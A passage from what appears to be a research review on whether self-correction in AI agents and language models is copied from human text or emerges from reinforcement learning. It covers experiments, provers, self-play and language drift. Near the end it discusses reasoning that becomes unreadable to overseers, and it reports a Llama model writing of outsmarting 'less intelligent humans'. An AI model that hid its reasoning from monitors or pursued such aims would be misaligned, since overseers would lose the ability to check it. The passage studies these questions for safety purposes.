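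Wu and Xiao describe the mechanism as a comparison between the echo and the message the agent meant to send. Part of their evidence is that a probe could read the chosen token from an agent's hidden state with 100% accuracy, but the token actually sent with only 74.7% accuracy. This difference was inevitable, because the agent computes its hidden state before any random replacement. The agent's behaviour is better evidence, because it can respond to a mismatch only if it has kept something to compare with the echo, such as its own state, from which it can work out the right token.

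The results are less clear on whether the agents made the right correction. In a version of the game where an agent's state could change partway through, agents nearly always responded to a mismatch with the token for their current state, which is the right repair. In another analysis, however, the new token matched the one in the echo in 39% of cases. The strength of the response also varied a great deal, and with ordinary noise, only three of the ten pairs often sent another message after a corrupted one.

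This is good evidence that agents can learn to detect and repair an error without human text, but the conditions were favourable. The environment supplied the echo, which revealed the error almost directly. The Bayes-adaptive argument relies on similarly direct feedback. The error also came from noise, which had replaced the correct message the agent chose. The agent therefore learned that its message had been changed, not that its own choice had been a mistake.

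Language models have a kind of echo, because each token they write becomes part of their input. Sampling can create a mismatch between what a model predicted and what it reads back, when it selects a token the model had given a low probability. But most errors in a chain of thought involve no such mismatch. When a model miscounts the letters in a word, the text it reads back matches what it predicted, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the error.

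### Self-monitoring modules that agents ignored

If self-monitoring is useful in a changing world, agents with ready-made tools for it might do better. *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration* (Xie, 2026) tested this with agents that look for food and avoid predators. In the harder versions of the task, which are non-IID because the world shifts, predators switch between aggressive and passive phases, some of the food is poisonous but looks the same as the rest, and the agent's observations are noisy.

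Xie gave each agent three additional modules. One estimated the agent's confidence and its surprise at changes in its own internal state. Another predicted that internal state five steps ahead. The third estimated how much time had passed, and this estimate adjusted how heavily the agent weighted future rewards. The agent received the modules' outputs as extra inputs and could use or ignore them.

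Across 20 repetitions in each setting, the modules had no statistically significant benefit. Their outputs had become nearly constant (the confidence estimate, for example, had a standard deviation below 0.006), and artificially changing them had almost no effect on the agent's choices. The modules had learned to predict the agent's internal states, but nothing in their training made those predictions useful for finding food or escaping predators.

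Xie then built the modules into the way the agent makes decisions. Low confidence made the agent explore more, and surprise triggered the sharing of information between parts of the network. The agent's prediction of its future state went directly into the part that chooses actions. In the changing world, this agent did better than the one with add-on modules by 0.62 standard deviations, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). Most of the gain came from using the predictions to choose actions.

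But the redesigned agent did not significantly outperform an agent with no self-monitoring (0.15 standard deviations, *p* = 0.67). An ordinary network of the same size also did about as well. Xie therefore suggests that the redesign may only have removed a slight harm caused by the unused modules.

The results are evidence against a loose version of the convergence explanation, in which any changing environment leads agents to monitor themselves. They are only weak evidence against the stricter version, because the task may not have been hard enough in the right way. An agent that can see food and predators can do fairly well with fixed reactions, and it has no plan or message to go back and correct. Training also lasted at most 50,000 steps, compared with a billion for the Sokoban agents. Wu and Xiao's agents, by contrast, had a signal that indicated when a correction would earn more reward,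 and they learned to use it.

### Uncertainty in animals

Animals also learn without reading, and some behave as if they know when they are unsure. *AI Awareness* (2025), a review by Li, Shi and colleagues, cites evidence of this in dolphins, primates and birds. Pigeons, for instance, have sought out information that made it easier to tell stimuli apart. Wu and Xiao mention similar evidence in rhesus monkeys, and suggest that such abilities appear where an animal's environment rewards them. Some researchers argue, however, that real metacognition requires language, because an animal without it can't attribute mental states to itself.

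A rival account explains such behaviour by associative learning, in which an animal links a stimulus and a response to the reward that usually follows. Suppose a dolphin earns 1 unit of reward for classifying a tone correctly and 0.6 for skipping the trial. If it classifies clear tones correctly 95% of the time and ambiguous ones 50% of the time, it earns more by skipping the ambiguous ones. It might skip them because it feels unsure, or because it has learned that answering them brings 0.5 on average, which would require no knowledge of its own mind. New tones would help to separate the accounts, since the animal would have no history of rewards for them, although it could still generalise from similar tones. As Li and colleagues note, animals can't report what they know, so the evidence depends on how researchers interpret their behaviour.

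Even on the more generous reading, skipping a hard trial is a narrow form of reflection. The animal monitors its uncertainty and acts on it, but doesn't revisit and correct its reasoning. This behavior is also weak evidence about what learning from reward within a single lifetime can produce, because evolution may have provided much of the ability. Monkeys and dolphins are mammals like us, so their abilities may not have arisen independently of ours. Birds are more distantly related to us, so clear evidence of metacognition in them would better support the convergence explanation.

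### Which parts of reflection have appeared

Artificial agents have shown two parts of reflection without learning from human text. Wu and Xiao's agents detected errors in their messages, and the Sokoban agents revised plans that ran into obstacles. In both cases, detecting a fault changed what the system did next. Unlike the original search-trace models, these agents had no examples to copy. The results also mean that a system doesn't need language to revise its own steps.

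In each case, however, the agent could check its work against something definite, such as a wall that blocked its path or an echo that showed a message had changed. Much of the reflection that people value in language models has no such reference. A model that doubts an assumption in a proof, or suspects that it has misread a question, must decide both what counts as an error and whether it has made one. None of the agents described here has shown that it can evaluate its own reasoning in this open-ended way.

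That may be because their tasks never required it. A Sokoban level has fixed rules and a clear goal, and the communication game involves only three private states. The networks are also tiny compared with language models. The Sokoban agent that Taufeeque and colleagues studied has about 1.3 million parameters. An agent that learned to question its own assumptions without text would be much stronger evidence for convergence, but it would need a task in which unexamined assumptions regularly reduced its reward.

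## What each explanation predicts for systems trained on non-human data

Small agents can learn to abandon a blocked path or resend a garbled message without any human text. Before extending that result to other systems, it helps to write down what each explanation predicts for them, so that its defenders can't adjust it later to fit new results.

The table covers four kinds of system. Its entries are inferences from the explanations, and some defenders of these explanations might draw different ones. Under the convergence explanation, a task is hard enough if it meets the conditions from theory: mistakes can be repaired, checks do better than chance, and first tries are unreliable.

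| System | View | Should reflection appear? | In what form? | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor trained on genomes, sensor data or cellular automata | Copying | Only if the data contains recoveries | The same recoveries | Repair of its own errors after training on data without recoveries |
| | Convergence | Only where its own guesses affect what it computes next | Early guesses that later computation overturns | No such repair, even on hard sequences |
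| | Mixed | Internal signs of error, with little repair | Hidden states that differ after an error | Reliable repair without reward or examples |
| RL agent trained from random weights on games or formal proof | Copying | No | None | Returns to earlier positions that follow faults and lead to success |
| | Convergence | Yes, if some early attempts succeed | Undone moves, overwritten plans | Strong results on tasks full of hidden dead ends, without any returns |
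| | Mixed | Perhaps, but slowly and crudely | Whatever moves the design makes easy | Reflection as quick and as broad as a text-trained model's |
| Self-play reasoner that starts from a text-trained base | Copying | Yes | The base model's wording and habits | Equal reflection from a base that never read corrections |
| | Convergence | Yes, mostly where checking helps | The base model's language, at least at first | No more reflection where it helps than where it doesn't |
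| | Mixed | Yes | Inherited words, with reward deciding when to use them | Use that stays the same whatever the reward favours |
| Text-trained model after very long RL | Copying | Yes, unless reward removes it | Recognisably human checks | New kinds of check with no source in the training text |
| | Convergence | Yes | Possibly unreadable to people | Loss of repair on tasks where repair still pays |
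| | Mixed | Yes | Drifting words, with the useful checks intact | Useful checks that vanish along with the words |

The explanations differ most on agents that start from random weights, because if reflection is copied from human text, these agents should show none. The convergence and mixed views predict almost the same result after very long RL, so testing a model trained that way would do little to show which of the two is right.

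### Predicting sequences that nobody wrote

Non-human data can also contain examples of self-correction. A heating system's log shows the temperature overshooting and then returning to its target, and a model trained to predict the log could learn that pattern by copying it. A fair test of whether reflection can arise without copying therefore requires training sequences in which nothing corrects itself.

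Cellular automata come close to this. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once, each according to the cells around it. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on 12-by-12 grids whose cells had ten possible states. They cut each grid into 2-by-2 patches and gave each of the 10,000 possible patches its own token. The rule for updating the cells was a small random neural network, and every sequence had a new one, so the model had to infer the rule from the earlier grids to predict well.

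This task is non-IID in that the rule keeps changing. But during training the model always continues from a true sequence, never from its own mistakes, so learning to repair mistakes would help it little. It must update its estimate of the rule, but a network can do that without evaluating any earlier step.

Lee and colleagues then trained the same models on ordinary text. Their larger models, trained first on 164 million tokens of automata, had perplexity (a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token) about 4% to 6% lower than models that started on text. The gains in reasoning were smaller. On school mathematics problems, for example, the share solved within 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. Most of the benefit came from the attention layers.

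Even these gains may not be robust. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced a 5.4% improvement in perplexity, then changed the random initial values of the token representations. Both models improved, but the one trained only on text improved more, and the gap closed. With total computation held constant, training partly on automata never beat training only on text, even when that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens. Training on automata helped when it was extra computation and text was scarce, but that benefit had disappeared by 1 billion tokens of text.

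Stern and colleagues also found that models lost what they had learned from the automata once training on text began. This could complicate a test of the two explanations. Lee and colleagues hope eventually to train models entirely on synthetic data, then add meaning with a small, selected body of text. Researchers could filter corrections out of that text far more easily than out of the web, and then see whether RL still produced reflection. But if models forget what they learned from the synthetic data, they would need so much text that corrections would again be hard to filter out.

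Perplexity and test scores don't measure reflection, so these studies don't settle the first row of the table. A more direct test would train a looped network, like the one Cui and Ye examined, on automata alone. Researchers could count how often its leading guess changed between passes, then plant a wrong guess in its hidden state and see whether later passes removed it. If the network repaired planted guesses faster than it changed correct ones, that would support convergence.

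### A prover that starts from random weights

Formal proof is a better test because mistakes there have consequences for the system that makes them. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof. The user starts with a goal and applies commands called tactics, each of which either proves a goal or replaces it with other goals that together imply it.

Suppose a prover starts from random weights, trains without human proofs, and receives a reward of 1 for a complete proof within 50 steps and 0 otherwise. Its goal is "7 is even or 7 is odd". One tactic replaces this goal with "7 is even", and another with "7 is odd". The first can't lead to a proof because 7 is not even, but the proof assistant accepts it because a proof that 7 is even would prove the theorem. The proof assistant rejects only invalid steps, so the prover has to recognise from the new goal itself that it has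 chosen the wrong tactic.

Going back saves a prover a lot of work if it can recognise dead ends. Suppose a proof has ten forks in a row, each with one good branch and one dead end, and the prover guesses at each fork but recognises a dead end at once. It needs an average of 15 tactics if it can undo its last choice and take the other branch, compared with 2,046 if it has to start again from the beginning each time.

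The difficulty is getting the first reward. With 20 possible tactics at each step and one right choice, a random prover finds a one-step proof in 5% of attempts, but a five-step proof only once in 3.2 million attempts. It would need a supply of easy theorems. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes an agent that invents its own conjectures and trains on them. During training, it steadily improved at proving theorems from a logic textbook and a game about natural numbers, neither of which it trained on.

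A prover can't write "wait", but its log records which goal each tactic applies to. If the prover applies a tactic to a goal it had already replaced, it has gone back. Counting these returns isn't enough, because a random prover will also go back sometimes. Researchers could start the prover from "7 is even" in some runs and "7 is odd" in others, with both goals reached from the same fork. The two goals look almost alike, so a prover that returns much more often from the false one must be responding to its content. The sensitivity measure that Kou and colleagues used for "wait" would work here too.

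The prover should also choose a different tactic after it backtracks. If it repeats the same one, it has not used the result of the failed attempt. Preventing it from backtracking should reduce the number of proofs it finds in a fixed number of steps, with the largest drop on theorems with hidden dead ends.

Some provers might have no command for going back. Backtracking would then look like a new attempt at the original goal, after a series of correct statements that the finished proof never uses. Aimless exploration would also leave unused statements, so the tests of timing would still be necessary.

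Wu, Norrish and colleagues (2021), in *TacticZero*, built a real prover close to this one. It keeps every unfinished version of a proof, and before each step a network scores how easy each remaining goal looks. The scores in a version add up to a total *v<sub>i</sub>*, and the prover continues from version *i* with probability

*e*<sup>*v<sub>i</sub>*</sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *e*<sup>*v<sub>j</sub>*</sup>

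In one simple proof, a sensible tactic leaves two goals, and a poor one then turns them into three. If the totals are −2 for the original goal, −1 for the two goals and −1.5 for the three, the prover would return to the two goals about 51% of the time and continue with the three about 31% of the time.

After training, the prover proved 132 of 268 new theorems. Wu and colleagues also tested it with its learned choice of tactics but with fixed search rules for choosing between versions of the proof. It proved 116 with the best rule and 112 when it always continued from the newest version. Training on reward, without human proofs, had therefore taught the prover something useful about when to go back.

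The experiment is weaker evidence about where the move itself comes from, because the designers gave the prover its list of earlier versions. They also rewarded partial progress and replayed old successes to it. The part of the network that processes formulas had learned from 4,360 definitions and theorems in a human-written library. A prover without any of this help would be a much harder test for the convergence explanation.

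Other provers that learn from their own attempts are less informative. *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving* (Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues, 2018) describes a prover that simulates many attempts with Monte Carlo search, so the search algorithm already provides the way out of a bad line, as it does in AlphaZero. The system in *Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation* (2019) prunes its proofs before training on them. Pruning presumably removes most wrong turns, so the network would train on the kind of flawless paths from which Wei and Kim's imitator learned nothing about backtracking.

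### Self-play from a text-trained model

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model sets and solves three kinds of Python task: predicting a program's output, finding an input that would produce a given output, and writing a program to fit some examples. The model's reward for proposing a task is 1 minus its success rate at solving it, or 0 if it always or never succeeds. A task it solves once in eight tries therefore gets a reward of 0.875.

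This training used no human-written problems except a starter program that returns its input. Average mathematics scores still rose from 27.5% to 38.4% for a general 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 23.9% to 39.1% for a version specialised in code.

The model did something close to reflection when it searched for inputs. In one example, it had to find an input that would make a program return 1. It tried a list, worked through the program by hand, and found that the program returned nothing. It wrote "This doesn't match our output" and tried other inputs until one worked. During training, the model's answers also lengthened most on this kind of task, and only modestly when it had to predict outputs.

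Convergence and the mixed view would both predict that difference. A model looking for an input can compare its result with a target, as a Countdown player can, whereas a model predicting an output has no target and can only repeat the calculation. Since the same model did both tasks, a difference in pretraining can't explain the contrast. However, longer answers are only an indirect sign of reflection, and the pretraining text might also have contained more trial and error on problems that involve finding an input.

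Models trained by self-play could also have inherited reflection from human text. Zeng and colleagues had found frequent verification and backtracking in Qwen-2.5-7B before any RL. The specialised model's larger gain suggests that the text a model was trained on earlier affects how much it gains from self-play. A Llama model, which started out weaker, gained much less. It also wrote of a plan to outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", wording that probably came from science fiction rather than Python.

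### The "era of experience" and a reply

David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, make a broader case for learning without human data in their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience". Silver and Sutton argue, in Wu and Xiao's summary, that agents that learn from their own interaction with an environment will get past the limits of human-generated data, and may find strategies that would never occur to a person. *The Shape of the Ask*, a critical essay, reports that Silver restated his view in an April 2026 *WIRED* interview, describing language models as fundamentally limited by their dependence on human-generated data.

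Even if Silver and Sutton are right, reflection in these agents need not become unrecognisable or give way to something else, because a strange solution can come from a familiar process. TacticZero found a proof about lists that was far shorter than the one a person had written for the library, and it did so by trying an approach, giving up on it and going back. Any agent that makes mistakes it can repair has a reason to check its work, whatever strategies it discovers.

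The checks may well use concepts that people don't have. An agent could compare positions by a quantity that people have no name for, and in that case nobody reading its internal states would see anything like a doubt. Its returns to earlier choices would still be visible in its behaviour, and experimenters could test those returns in the same way as the prover's.

A further, practical reply is that learning from experience needs a starting point. Zhao and colleagues end their paper by welcoming the era of experience, but their model could already read, program and do mathematics when that learning began. Silver and Sutton's defenders can answer that human text is only a temporary aid. That may be true, but it remains a prediction until a system reasons broadly without such text.

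### Reasoning that drifts from ordinary language

A text-trained model can also move away from human ways of writing. Outcome rewards put no direct pressure on it to keep its reasoning readable. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define drift as the average divergence between human writing and the model's output:

LD(*π*) = E<sub>*x*</sub>[*D*<sub>KL</sub>(*P*(· | *x*) ‖ *π*(· | *x*))]

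Here *x* is a prompt, *P* is the distribution of human reasoning and answers, and *π* is the model's distribution. *D*<sub>KL</sub> is large when the model gives very low probability to things that people would write. The paper proves that outcome-reward RL sets no upper limit on how far *π* can drift from *P*, while fine-tuning on a fixed body of examples does. This shows that RL permits drift, but not that RL causes it.

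Limiting drift also limits the reward a model can reach, according to a further theorem. A model can still become more accurate without its reasoning becoming less readable, because the definition of drift includes the answers as well as the reasoning. Suppose people answer a question wrongly 10% of the time, and a model copies their reasoning exactly but errs once in a million. Its drift is about 1.06. If it errs once in a trillion with the same reasoning, its drift is about 2.44. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that drift in the answers alone can satisfy the theorem, and they count it as a change in what the reasoning means.

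Their experiments are more relevant to reflection. They trained three small base models on school mathematics, using RL in some runs and fine-tuning on worked solutions in others. They then gave part of a model's reasoning, without the question, to other small models and asked them to guess the original model's answer. In the last two columns of the table, a negative number means RL produced less readable reasoning than fine-tuning did at matched accuracy.

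| Base model | Accuracy before and after RL | Readability to other models | Readability to models from other RL runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% → 23% | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% → 12% | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% → 79% | +0.01 | +0.39 |

The accuracy before RL counts a problem as solved if the model's first or last answer was right. Qwen could already do most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma had to learn something new, and their reasoning became harder to follow, even for copies of the same model from other RL runs. Sullivan and Koller conclude that reasoning drifts when a model discovers new behaviour, and that it drifts in a different direction each time.

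That conclusion rests on three models and one dataset. The experiments compare RL with fine-tuning, not long RL with short, so they don't show that drift keeps growing as RL continues. Evidence from larger models is suggestive. R1-Zero mixed English with Chinese, and the form and frequency of "wait" changed during OLMo-3's long training run. Sullivan and Koller also reproduce reasoning by OpenAI's GPT-5 that was uncovered by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It contains the line "Ear illusions." and soon afterwards "Better: We'll", followed by stray punctuation. A reader can't tell whether "Better" introduces a revision there or is noise.

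### When the words of reflection are missing

A lack of reflective words could mislead developers who read a model's reasoning to find out what it intends to do. Mistral-Small-24B learned to verify and backtrack almost without writing "wait", and a prover does so without any words. According to Sullivan and Koller, a 2025 study by Jose found that removing the illegible parts of models' reasoning considerably reduced their performance, so text that people can't read may still help the model. Planting an error and measuring how often the model recovers is a safer test than searching for words. It also works on systems that never learned a human language.

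The copying explanation predicts that removing reflective text from the training data would largely eliminate a model's ability to reflect. The convergence explanation predicts that RL on hard tasks would restore it, and the mixed view predicts that a cruder form might slowly return. Nobody has run RL on a model pretrained on a thoroughly filtered corpus, so a developer who wanted to remove the ability couldn't rely on filtering to do it.

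Filtering people's corrections out of the training data could make a model harder to supervise. A model trained on those corrections has a readable way to express its own. A model that learned to check its work through reward alone might become just as good at repairing its plans without leaving any sign that a person could recognise.
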